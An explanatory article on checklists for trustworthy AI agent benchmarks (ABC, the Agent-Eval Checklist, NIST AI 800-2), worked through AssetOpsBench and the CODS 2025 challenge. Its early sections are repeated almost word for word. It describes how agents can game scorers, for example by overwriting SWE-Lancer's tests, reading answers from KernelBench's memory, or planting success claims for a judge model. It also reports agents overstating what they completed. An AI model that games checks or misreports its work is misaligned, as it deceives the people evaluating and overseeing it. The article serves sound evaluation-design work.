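# Checklists for Trustworthy AI Agent Benchmarks

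## What an agent benchmark measures, and how its score can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track progress from year to year. An agent benchmark tests AI agents, which are AI models that work on a task over many steps, use tools, and act on an environment such as a website, a code repository or a maintenance database. AI companies report agent-benchmark scores for their new models, and other people make decisions based on those scores.

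A benchmark score is informative only if an agent needs the ability being tested to score well. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that several widely used benchmarks fail this requirement, some of them badly, and began to publish checklists that a benchmark's builder or a sceptical reader can verify item by item.

### From prompt to score

IBM researchers and their collaborators built AssetOpsBench, an agent benchmark for industrial equipment maintenance. Its data include 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 maintenance work orders from real building systems, mainly four chillers (machines that supply cold water for cooling) and two air handling units. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents 141 tasks, developed over 18 months with reliability engineers. The set has since grown to 467, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial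 Asset Operations* (2026).

Task 507 is a request for the predicted energy consumption of Chiller 9 at the MAIN site in the week of 27 April 2020. A language model cannot answer this alone because it has no access to the sensor data. It needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In one of AssetOpsBench's two standard scaffolds, a supervising model repeatedly writes out a thought, takes an action and reads the result. Its actions are mostly calls to four specialist sub-agents, which handle sensor data, failure modes, time-series forecasting and work orders.

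A sound run on task 507 goes roughly as follows. The supervisor has the sensor sub-agent list Chiller 9's sensors and picks the one that measures power input. It requests that sensor's history, giving the site, machine, and start and end dates, and receives the path to a file with the readings. The file shows a power input of 0.0 from 20 to 25 April. The chiller was off, so there is nothing to forecast from, and the correct final answer is that the data are insufficient.

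The trajectory is the full record of a run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls, observations and final output. The harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the agent and passes the result to the scorer. The scorer determines whether the run succeeded. It can be a set of software tests, a rule for matching text, a check on the state of a database, or a second language model, known as a judge model.

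AssetOpsBench's main scorer is a judge model, Llama 4 Maverick. The judge's prompt contains the question, a written description of the expected behaviour, and the agent's reasoning and final response. It gives separate true-or-false verdicts on whether the agent completed the task, whether it retrieved the right data, and whether the result matches the expected one. The harness runs the judge five times on each trajectory and averages the verdicts, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. GPT-4.1, the best of the seven models that Patel and colleagues compared, reached a task completion score of 65%.

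That 65% belongs to the model and the scaffold jointly. With a different scaffold, which drafts a complete plan before it carries out any step, GPT-4.1 fell to 38% on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from the AI company, makes the general point that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a model and its scaffold working together. (Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the harness that runs the test.)

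### Two links between ability and verdict

A reader wants to know whether an agent can analyse maintenance data. The benchmark supplies a list of true-or-false verdicts. Getting from the verdicts back to the ability takes two separate inferences, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, state a condition for each. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist rests on this pair. Write A for "the agent has the ability being tested", S for "the agent solved the task" and V for "the scorer reports success". Then:

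- **Task validity** is A ⇔ S: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability.
- **Outcome validity** is S ⇔ V: the scorer reports success if and only if the agent solved the task.

Each "if and only if" contains two implications, and either can fail. The benchmark produces false passes, which make the score too high, when an agent without the ability can still solve the task or when the scorer reports success on an unsolved task. It produces false failures, which make the score too low, when a capable agent cannot solve the task or when the scorer rejects a correct solution.

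The best-known false passes come from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rule and refuse. The scorer then checks that the booking database is unchanged, so a program that does nothing also passes. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set. Zhu and colleagues found that a null agent, a trivial program used to measure what score is possible without ability, therefore scored 38% and beat an agent based on GPT-4o.

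This false pass could be a failure of task validity, because the task was solvable without knowledge of ticketing rules, or of outcome validity, because the scorer counted inaction as a correct refusal. Zhu and colleagues use the case to illustrate the first and also list it as a violation of their outcome checks. I don't think the label matters much, since the false pass is the same either way.

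## What an agent benchmark measures, and how its score can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track progress from year to year. An agent benchmark tests AI agents, which are AI models that work on a task over many steps, use tools, and act on an environment such as a website, a code repository or a maintenance database. AI companies report agent-benchmark scores for their new models, and other people make decisions based on those scores.

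An agent benchmark's score is informative only if an agent needs the ability being tested to score well. In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed that several widely used benchmarks fail this requirement, some of them badly, and began to publish checklists of items that a benchmark's builder or a sceptical reader can verify one by one. The purpose of these items is easier to understand with some knowledge of how a benchmark runs a task and scores the result.

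### From prompt to score

IBM researchers and their collaborators built AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for industrial equipment maintenance. Its data include 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 maintenance work orders from real building systems, mainly four chillers (machines that supply cold water for cooling) and two air handling units. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents 141 tasks, developed over 18 months with reliability engineers. The set has since grown to 467, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026).

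Task 507 is to predict the energy consumption of Chiller 9 at the MAIN site for the week of 27 April 2020. A language model cannot do this alone because it has no access to the sensor data. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In one of AssetOpsBench's two standard scaffolds, a supervising model repeatedly writes out a thought, takes an action and reads the result. Its actions are mostly calls to four specialist sub-agents, which handle sensor data, failure modes, time-series forecasting and work orders.

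A sound run on task 507 goes roughly as follows. The supervisor has the sensor sub-agent list the sensors on Chiller 9 and picks the one that measures power input. It requests that sensor's history, giving the site, machine, start date and end date, and receives the path to a file with the readings. The file shows a power input of 0.0 from 20 to 25 April. The chiller was off, so there is nothing to forecast from, and the correct final answer is that the data are insufficient.

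The trajectory is the full record of a run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls, observations and final output. The harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the agent and passes the result to the scorer, which decides whether the run succeeded. The scorer can be a set of software tests, a rule for matching text, a check on the state of a database, or a second language model, called a judge model.

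AssetOpsBench's main scorer is a judge model, Llama 4 Maverick. The judge's prompt contains the question, a written description of the expected behaviour, the agent's reasoning and its final response. The judge returns true or false on three points: whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data, and produced the expected result. The harness runs the judge five times on each trajectory and averages the verdicts, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. GPT-4.1, the best of the seven models that Patel and colleagues compared, scored 65% on task completion.

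That 65% belongs to the model and the scaffold jointly. With a different scaffold, which drafts a complete plan before it carries out any step, GPT-4.1 fell to 38% on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from the AI company, makes the general point that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a model and its scaffold working together. (Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the harness that runs the test.)

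### Two links between ability and verdict

A reader wants to know whether an agent can analyse maintenance data. The benchmark supplies a list of true-or-false verdicts. Getting from the verdicts back to the ability takes two separate inferences, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, state a condition for each. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist rests on this pair. Write A for "the agent has the ability being tested", S for "the agent solved the task" and V for "the scorer reports success". Then:

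- Task validity is A ⇔ S: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability.
- Outcome validity is S ⇔ V: the scorer reports success if and only if the agent solved the task.

Each "if and only if" contains two implications, so each can fail in two ways. The benchmark produces false passes, which make the score too high, when an agent without the ability can still solve the task or the scorer reports success on an unsolved one. It produces false failures, which make the score too low, when a capable agent cannot solve the task or the scorer rejects a correct solution.

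τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer, can produce false passes. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rule and refuse. The scorer passes the agent if the booking database is unchanged, so a program that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such a null agent (a trivial program run to find the score obtainable without ability) scored 38% on the airline tasks, the share that are impossible, and beat an agent based on GPT-4o.

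This could be a failure of task validity, because the task may have been solvable without any knowledge of ticketing rules, or of outcome validity, because the scorer may have mistaken inaction for a correct refusal. Zhu and colleagues use the case to illustrate a breach of task validity and also list it against their outcome checks. The classification matters little, since the agent gets a false pass either way.

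Task 507 in AssetOpsBench is similar, because the right answer is that no forecast is possible. But the description of the expected answer includes the power sensor and the run of zero readings, so the judge should not accept a bare "insufficient data". A program that always refuses will also fail task 511, which is almost the same question about the same chiller but with a different week of data, where the right response is an actual forecast.

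Other shortcuts bypass the task altogether. SWE-Lancer, which tests whether agents can do freelance software work, gave them read and write access to the file system that held the tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but anyone can list the contents of such an archive and overwrite them without the password. An agent could therefore replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks.

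An agent can also fail a task even though it has the ability the task is meant to test. Rate limits on the websites in WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing, stopped agents from finishing tasks. Anthropic describes a subtler problem from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it at one particular path, an agent can fail just because it saved the script somewhere else. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken.

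Errors in the scorer are at least as common. WebArena relies partly on a judge model, and ddkang's blog post about the same checklist, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, reports that the judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the duration of a route that takes 63 minutes. Conventional software tests can be wrong too. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the input, so it passed programs that would have failed on other shapes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

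Scorers also reject good work. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of them on live websites, and its scorer finds items on a page by their names in the page's code. The websites changed after the benchmark came out, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and lowered the leading open-source agent's score there by 28 points. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the scorer marked it as a failure. Anthropic has a stake in how its model is scored, and whether using a loophole should count as success is debatable, but the scorer clearly wasn't designed to handle such a solution.

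AssetOpsBench may carry this kind of risk in task 511, where the description of the expected answer includes confirmation that the agent recovered from initial errors in its analysis. A judge that applied this literally would fail an agent that made no initial errors. This concern rests only on the task's wording, not on measured results. The benchmark's team measured how well candidate judges agreed with four domain experts on a sample of 40 tasks. GPT-4.1, which scored highest as an agent, matched the experts on only 69% of judgments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). The team chose Llama 4 Maverick as the judge because it agreed with the experts more closely.

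False passes and false failures can also cancel out, so a benchmark that misgrades many tasks might still report an average score close to the true one. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that either link holds.

### Why agents are harder to test than multiple choice

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one label from a short list, and the label is scored by comparing it with a key. The key may contain mistakes, but the comparison is trivial, and it is easy to calculate that blind guessing would score 25% on average with four options. For an agent benchmark, the equivalent baseline is unknown until someone runs a null agent, which does nothing. On τ-bench, the null agent scored higher than a real agent.

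Part of the difficulty is the environment. The builder has to construct it, supply working tools, clear leftovers between tasks and keep everything running. Any fault can give the agent a shortcut or block a valid solution. ddkang calls these environments "fragile simulators". OSWorld shows that a scorer can be correct at release and wrong a year later without anyone changing it.

An agent may produce a paragraph, a software patch, edited files or a changed database, and many different versions can be correct, so no answer key can list them all. What the agent writes can also differ from what it did. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but a grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. This problem matters for AssetOpsBench because its judge works from the agent's own account of its reasoning and its answer. When Patel and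 colleagues used an automated procedure to look for new kinds of failure in 881 trajectories, it flagged 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed.

### Doubts that remain when the task and the scorer are sound

Even if both links hold on every task, a reader of a leaderboard has reasons to be cautious, especially when many teams are competing for rank. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) organised a competition on AssetOpsBench. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, they name three requirements that address those reasons: hidden-phase evaluation, scoring auditability and trajectory-level failure analysis.

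A hidden phase is a final evaluation on tasks that competitors could neither see nor get scores on beforehand. It checks whether a team has adapted to one set of tasks. A team can do this without reading any of the questions, by resubmitting after every score and keeping whatever changes happened to help. Fresh tasks show how much of the gain carries over.

Scoring auditability means that an outsider can recompute every published score and rank from released records. Once there is a verdict on each result, organisers decide which submission counts, put several components on a common scale, weight them and add them up. A mistake in any of these steps can change the winner even if every verdict is correct.

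Trajectory-level failure analysis means reading run records to find out why runs passed or failed. An agent can pass by a lucky guess or fail because a tool crashed, and the verdict alone does not distinguish these cases from passes and failures that reflect the agent's ability. These practices do not replace the validity conditions. A defective scorer produces defective scores even on hidden tasks, and an auditor who recomputes the total from wrong verdicts will get the same wrong total.

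### The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge

The competition was part of CODS 2025, an Indian data-science conference. ACM IKDD's official announcement, *CODS 2025 Agentic AI Challenge*, invited participants to build agents for predictive maintenance, fault diagnosis, work-order generation and root-cause analysis. The competition is a useful test case because its organisers released enough material for others to examine it, and later compared it with a checklist published after it ended.

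There were two tracks. In the planning track, teams could edit the prompt and code that turn a question into a plan, but not the software that carried out the plan. In the execution track, teams could not change the planning prompt, but they could rewrite how the system ran the steps, passed information between them and recovered from errors. Every team used LLaMA-3-70B, so none could gain an advantage from a stronger model.

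In *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a team tested its agent locally on sample data, then uploaded the code as an archive to Codabench, a competition platform. The platform checked the format and ran the agent on tasks whose wording the team never saw, and a judge model scored each run on six dimensions. The agent and the evaluator ran in separate containers, which are sealed-off software environments. SWE-Lancer lacked this separation. Teams received scores and grouped descriptions of their agent's failures, but no trajectories.

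During the development phase, each submission ran on 11 tasks. The public score was the percentage of tasks completed, so each task was worth about 9.1 points. The organisers did not reveal which questions they were using. After the deadline, they ran each team's best public submission in each track on 11 hidden tasks. The final ranking used a composite score, a weighted sum of components from both phases and both tracks.

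Both sets covered the same five categories, and the organisers paired the tasks one to one:

| Category (tasks per phase) | A development task | Its hidden counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data (2) | Retrieve the metadata for Chiller 6 | Download the metadata for Chiller 3 |
| Failure modes (2) | List Chiller 6 failures detectable from its supply temperature | List those detectable from temperature and power sensors |
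| Forecasting models (2) | Is the TTM model supported? | Is the LSTM model supported? |
| Work orders (3) | Summarise the events for one machine in June 2020 | Summarise them for the first week of June 2020 |
| End-to-end (2) | List Chiller 6 failures detectable from its efficiency reading | List those detectable from temperature sensors |

In the retrospective, Patel and colleagues describe the hidden tasks as coming from "unseen asset classes", but the wording they print does not support this. Chiller 3 is the only machine in the hidden set that is missing from the development set, and it is another chiller. The hidden phase is better understood as a test on close variations of the development tasks.

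149 teams registered, with 349 declared members, of whom 45.8% were undergraduates and 27.8% worked in industry. Only 24 named teams and one anonymous account earned a public score above zero, and 11 teams had entries in both tracks, which the final ranking required. The server logged 300 submission attempts between 21 September and 13 November 2025. Of these, 234 finished, 53 failed the platform's conformance checks, 9 were cancelled and 4 were still running at the close. Other counts are higher, such as a platform total of 507 submissions, which includes entries from after the deadline.

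## What the checklists require and how they are scored

Patel and colleagues checked their finished competition against the Agent-Eval Checklist, a list of ten requirements. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, has 43 items and produces a percentage score. The US government's standards agency has also drafted guidance, but it gives neither a score nor a pass-or-fail result. A benchmark can get a respectable percentage under ABC despite a fault that would disqualify it under a list of requirements such as the Agent-Eval Checklist.

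### How Zhu and colleagues built ABC

Zhu and colleagues started with the benchmarks that AI companies cite when they announce new models. They searched the announcements and technical reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, published from January 2024 to March 2025, then added benchmarks that had won awards at academic conferences, for a total of 78. Most were not agentic because they consisted of factual questions, short programming exercises and other work that doesn't require multistep reasoning or running commands. In an appendix, the researchers counted 25 agentic benchmarks, and they went on to study a group of 17.

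The items came from the researchers' experience of building benchmarks, good practice in existing benchmarks, faults that others had documented, and advice from fields whose methods the scorers use. Software testing, the main such field, supplied the rule against "flaky" tests, which pass and fail unpredictably on the same program, and the rule that builders should measure how thorough their tests are.

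A table in the appendix traces ABC's items to their origins, which can include both good practices and flaws from the same benchmark. For example, τ-bench restores its database between runs, and ABC makes that a requirement. τ-bench also passed agents that did nothing, so ABC requires that trivial changes not be enough to reach the correct end state.

This method makes the list concrete but ties it to problems people had noticed by early 2025. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and that more capable agents may cause evaluation problems it does not address.

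### Task validity: T.1 to T.10

The ten task items protect the link between having the ability and solving the task. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, the score sheet from the University of Illinois group behind ABC, sorts them under tools, environment and reliability. (The sheet numbers its three parts I, II and III, where the paper uses the letters O, T and R.)

For tools, the builder states the version of everything the agent will use, such as Python (T.1), keeps any required online service available during the evaluation (T.2), and makes the harness stop or handle the error if a service goes down (T.3). Without these precautions, a capable agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as writing correct code for the wrong version of Python.

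In the environment, the harness must clear all leftover data between runs (T.4), the agent must have no access to the right answers (T.5), and the set-up must stay the same over time, which rules out live websites (T.6). Leftover data can help an agent as well as hinder it. For example, KernelBench ran its own correct program just before the agent's program in the same process, so the agent's program could read the right results out of memory. Zhu and colleagues use this case to illustrate T.4 in their text but mark it under T.5 in their assessment.

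The first two reliability items require someone to verify the reference answers (T.7) and check that each task is solvable (T.8). The benchmark should also include an "Oracle solver", ABC's term for a reference solver that can solve every task automatically (T.9). The last item concerns implementation faults that agents could exploit (T.10).

A reference solver shows that a task has a solution and that the scorer accepts that solution. It cannot reveal false passes, where the scorer accepts a failed attempt. A null agent can reveal some of them, but ABC lists that test as a reporting item, R.13. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, nine reported no result for a trivial agent. GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work, earned the point because its paper gave results for a search engine.

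The paper and the UIUC Kang Lab score sheet differ on T.10. The paper requires the builder to inspect odd results from pilot runs, such as agents that consistently fail easy tasks or succeed only on hard ones. The score sheet requires the implementation to be free of vulnerabilities that would let an agent pass without completing the task. A builder can prove that the inspection happened, but usually can't prove that a complex system has no exploitable flaw, so in practice a point for T.10 means that the assessors did not find one.

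### Outcome validity: items for each type of scorer

The 20 outcome items check whether the scorer's result correctly reflects whether the task was solved. An assessor uses only the items for the types of scorer the benchmark uses.

| Scorer | What the items require |
|---|---|
| Text matching, on the whole answer or part of it | Accept equivalent wording (O.a.1) and extra words (O.a.2) |
| Text matching on part of the answer | Handle negations such as "not" (O.b.1), resist an agent that lists every possible answer (O.b.2), and use reference answers that are hard to guess (O.b.3) |
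| Judge model | Give evidence of accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people (O.c.1), and resist attempts to manipulate the judge (O.c.2) |
| Unit tests, which check single functions, or end-to-end tests | Verify the tests (O.d.1) and measure their quality objectively, for example by the share of the code they run (O.d.2) |
| Fuzz tests, which run a program on automatically generated inputs | Include edge cases (O.e.1), cover all relevant kinds of input (O.e.2), and use inputs that affect the output (O.e.3) |
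| End-to-end tests, which simulate a user's whole workflow | Exercise all relevant parts of the code (O.f.1) and give repeatable results (O.f.2) |
| State check | Accept every state that a correct solution could produce (O.g.1), check what should have stayed the same (O.g.2), and require more than a trivial change (O.g.3) |
| Matching the final answer to a reasoning problem | State the required format (O.h.1) and keep the chance of a lucky guess low (O.h.2) |
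| Quality measure, such as the accuracy of a model the agent has trained | Choose a measure that an agent cannot exploit (O.i.1) |

Item O.e.3 concerns random test inputs that let a program pass without doing the required calculation. For example, relu(x) returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so a program that always returns 0 will pass a test that uses only negative numbers. Some KernelBench tasks had this problem. One computed the mean of softmax(x), which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. Their mean is always 1/n, so a program could return 1/n without computing softmax.

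O.g.2 exists because an agent can do what the user wanted and also do something harmful. For example, an agent could book the right flight but also cancel another customer's, and a scorer that checks only for the new booking would pass it. OSWorld lost this point because its scorer checked only the parts of the computer's state that were relevant to the task.

O.c.1 applies to AssetOpsBench, and the team's comparison of candidate judges with four experts is the kind of evidence it requires. But the item sets no minimum level of agreement, so the assessor has to decide how much is enough. Zhu and colleagues say in their main text that WebArena did not validate its judge, but in their detailed assessment they award it the point because its paper measured the judge's accuracy.

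### Reporting: R.1 to R.13

Judge models and software tests are never perfect, so any benchmark that relies on them will have some flaws. The reporting items are meant to make such a benchmark usable anyway by ensuring that readers know what the flaws are and how much they matter.

The first six items cover openness and purpose. The builder should release at least part of the benchmark (R.1) and its harness (R.2). The builder should also take measures, such as keeping a private test set, against contamination, where test tasks end up in a model's training data (R.3), and plan to update the tasks (R.4). The documentation should state how the results relate to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure (R.5) and whether the benchmark evaluates a model or a whole agent (R.6). The gap between GPT-4.1's scores with AssetOpsBench's two scaffolds shows why R.6 is needed.

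Three more items deal with known flaws. The builder describes the steps taken to prevent, find and correct them (R.7), discusses the likely effect of those that remain (R.8), and estimates that effect in numbers (R.9). For the final four, which help readers interpret the scores, the builder reports a measure of statistical significance such as a confidence interval (R.10), guidance on how to read the results given the flaws (R.11), a non-AI baseline such as human experts (R.12), and a score for a trivial agent (R.13). Only MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, earned the points for a plan to update tasks and for statistical significance.

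Zhu and colleagues wrote a model report to show what full marks would look like. They based it on BIRD, which tests whether agents can turn plain-language questions into database queries. Its estimate for R.9 works as follows. Let p₀ be the measured success rate and e the share of reference answers that are wrong. Assume that a wrong reference answer always reverses the verdict. The agent then truly succeeded if the scorer passed it and the reference was right, or if the scorer failed it and the reference was wrong. The estimated true success rate μ is therefore:

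μ = (1 − e)p₀ + e(1 − p₀) = e + (1 − 2e)p₀

In the model report, a check of 500 randomly chosen tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. An agent with a measured score of 60% would have an estimated true score of 57.7%. The report gives a confidence interval for this estimate and recommends using the interval when choosing between models.

The assumption behind the formula is too strong. The same model report gives a score of 0% for an agent that does nothing, and the formula would turn this into a true success rate of 11.65%. A wrong reference answer can make the scorer reject correct work, but it cannot make an empty response correct. The formula would still satisfy R.9, because the item requires a quantitative analysis but sets no standard for its quality.

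### From 43 items to one percentage

The assessor gives 1 point for each item the benchmark satisfies and 0 for each it does not. The score for each part of the checklist is the average over the items that apply, as a percentage, and the overall score is the average of the three parts' scores.

SWE-bench Verified is a convenient example. It gives agents real problem reports from open-source software projects and runs unit tests on the code changes they propose. Of the 20 outcome items, only the two on unit tests apply. The assessors awarded the point for verified tests and withheld the one for an objective measure of test quality, so the outcome score is 1/2, or 50. All ten task items got a point, for a task score of 100. On reporting, the benchmark earned 4 points out of 13, or 30.8: it is open, its harness is open, and its paper explains both what it measures and what kind of system it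 evaluates. The overall score is:

(50 + 100 + 30.8) / 3 = 60.3

The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, has the scores for all ten benchmarks. The ABC team did all ten assessments, though on the site it invites others to submit their own.

| Benchmark and what it tests | Outcome | Task | Reporting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
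| MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering) | 100 | 90 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA (general assistant work) | 100 | 60 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 50 | 100 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software work) | 50 | 80 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 50 | 100 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
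| BIRD (database queries) | 50 | 60 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 50 | 40 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | 0 | 80 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

These scores date from 2025, and the builders may have fixed some of the faults since.

The three parts count equally but contain different numbers of items, so the items have very unequal weights. For SWE-bench Verified, each outcome item is worth 16.7 points of the overall score, each task item 3.3 and each reporting item 2.6.

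This makes the overall score sensitive to single judgements, and one judgement on SWE-bench Verified is questionable. The assessors awarded the point for verified tests (O.d.1), but the reason they recorded would justify withholding it: the tests come directly from the software projects, and "the paper does not mention any verification process". The point may still be deserved, because Zhu and colleagues elsewhere describe the tests as manually vetted. Without it, the overall score would drop from 60.3 to 43.6, and SWE-bench Verified would fall from seventh place to last, behind KernelBench.

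There are similar doubts about τ-bench. WebArena lost the point for T.10 because an agent that does nothing could pass 4.4% of its tasks. Such an agent did far better on τ-bench, but the assessors gave τ-bench the point and commented that they had found no vulnerabilities. τ-bench therefore has a perfect task score of 100, and it lost points for the fault only under the outcome items.

The assessors also awarded points for items that did not apply. A benchmark that uses no online services automatically got the points for T.2 and T.3. Leaving those two items out would have lowered KernelBench's task score from 80 to 75.

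### Why an average can hide a disqualifying fault

KernelBench uses fuzz tests for scoring and satisfied none of the three items that ABC requires for them. It still scored 44.6 overall because it has open code, a stable environment and reasonable documentation. WebArena scored almost the same, 45.4, but it satisfied half of its outcome items and did badly mainly on the task items. The overall scores therefore don't show that the two benchmarks have different problems.

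A benchmark that scored 0 on outcome but had perfect task and reporting scores would still get a total of 66.7, higher than the totals of seven of the ten benchmarks in the table.

SWE-Lancer is an even clearer example of the problem. Agents could overwrite its tests, so it lost two of the ten task points, one for isolating agents from the answers (T.5) and one for having no exploitable faults (T.10). This lowered its overall score by only 6.7 points, and it ranked one place above SWE-bench Verified.

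An alternative is to require certain items and fail any benchmark that misses one of them. The results would then depend heavily on which items are required. By ABC's marks, if T.5 were the only required item, SWE-Lancer and KernelBench would fail and the other eight benchmarks would pass. If every applicable task and outcome item were required, only Cybench would pass. None of the ten satisfied all the reporting items, so none would pass if those were required too.

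A rule that no benchmark passes doesn't help anyone choose between benchmarks, so the required items should be ones whose failure makes the scores uninterpretable. Isolating the agent from the answers is a good candidate, but having a plan to update the tasks probably isn't. Each mark also matters more when the item is required. For example, τ-bench would pass a rule based on T.5 and T.10 because the assessors gave it both points. Running a null agent would have been a better requirement in that case because it produces a number that anyone can verify.

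The total percentage helps benchmark builders track progress as they fix faults, but readers deciding whether to trust a benchmark score learn more from the individual marks on isolation and on the scorer.

### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues published the Agent-Eval Checklist in 2026, after a demonstration that leading agent benchmarks could be broken. The description here comes entirely from Patel and colleagues, who used the checklist to assess their own competition and may have emphasised the parts most relevant to it.

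They describe it as a "minimum-bar checklist" with ten requirements, which suggests that a benchmark should meet all of them. Their discussion covers seven topics:

- isolation of the agent from the evaluator
- secrecy of the answers
- rotation of test instances, so that the tasks change over time
- prevention of tampering
- cleaning of the text that goes to a judge model
- read-only files
- robustness of the scorer

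Most of these have a rough counterpart in ABC. Isolation and secrecy correspond to T.5, tampering to T.10, and rotation to the plan for updating tasks in R.4. Under ABC, though, a benchmark that never changes its tasks loses only 2.6 points. Cleaning the judge's input corresponds to O.c.2. This matters because a judge model reads text that the agent wrote, which could include an instruction to report success.

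Robustness of the scorer seems broader than anything in ABC. Patel and colleagues found that one component of their composite score was on a different numerical scale from the others, and they regard this as the kind of fault the checklist is meant to catch. None of ABC's 43 items covers the arithmetic that combines several scores into a ranking, so a competition could get full marks under ABC and still announce the wrong winner.

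The seven topics are mostly about security, meaning stopping an agent from getting a score it has not earned. None of them covers whether each task is solvable or whether the reference answers are correct. Unsolvable tasks and incorrect reference answers produce false failures. If the topics fairly summarize the ten requirements, a benchmark could meet the minimum standard even if its tasks were broken.

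Having a safeguard in place does not appear to be enough for full credit. Patel and colleagues gave their competition only partial credit for cleaning the judge's input because nobody had tested the protection against deliberate attacks. They also gave it partial credit for read-only files because the documentation did not explicitly mention them. Partial credit is hard to reconcile with a minimum bar, and a strict assessor would probably count both requirements as unmet. The team recommends that future organisers apply the checklist before publishing results.

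### NIST's draft guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, numbered AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary. The draft covers agents as well as language models. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop AI systems, deploy them or evaluate them for others.

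The three sections of AI 800-2 follow the order of an evaluation: define the objectives and select benchmarks, run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. ABC is largely addressed to people who build benchmarks, while most readers of AI 800-2 will be using a benchmark that somebody else built. Even a benchmark with a perfect ABC score may measure the wrong thing for their purpose. For example, a hospital that wants an agent to maintain its cooling system would learn little from a flawless benchmark of freelance software work.

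Researchers at Princeton sent NIST comments on the draft. They describe its first two practices as defining clear evaluation objectives (1.1) and selecting benchmarks that meet them (1.2). They argue that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective and that accuracy alone is not sufficient.

The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Other institutions are using the draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links government institutes from ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES (2026) excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra problems,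 such as how to design the scaffold and configure the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs. For those problems it refers readers to several other documents, including AI 800-2.

On 24 November 2026, NIST released a separate draft, SP 2400-801, on a different kind of evaluation, and asked for comments by 22 February. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the draft, which covers uplift, or how much an AI system adds to what people can do. (SI is short for superintelligence.) The draft has its own number in a new series, so it does not appear to replace AI 800-2.

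An organisation could use the three documents together by following AI 800-2 to choose a benchmark, looking up or carrying out an ABC assessment of it, and treating the security topics in the Agent-Eval Checklist as conditions the benchmark has to meet.

| Document | What it covers | Who applies it | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 43 items on tasks, scorers and reporting | Builders during development, or outside assessors after release | Documents, code or experiments for each applicable item, such as verified answers or a judge's measured agreement with people | A percentage for each part and overall |
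| Agent-Eval Checklist, as Patel and colleagues describe it | Ten requirements, mostly on security and the robustness of the scorer | Benchmark builders and competition organisers, preferably before they publish results | Documented safeguards, tested against deliberate attacks where a judge model is involved | A verdict on each requirement |
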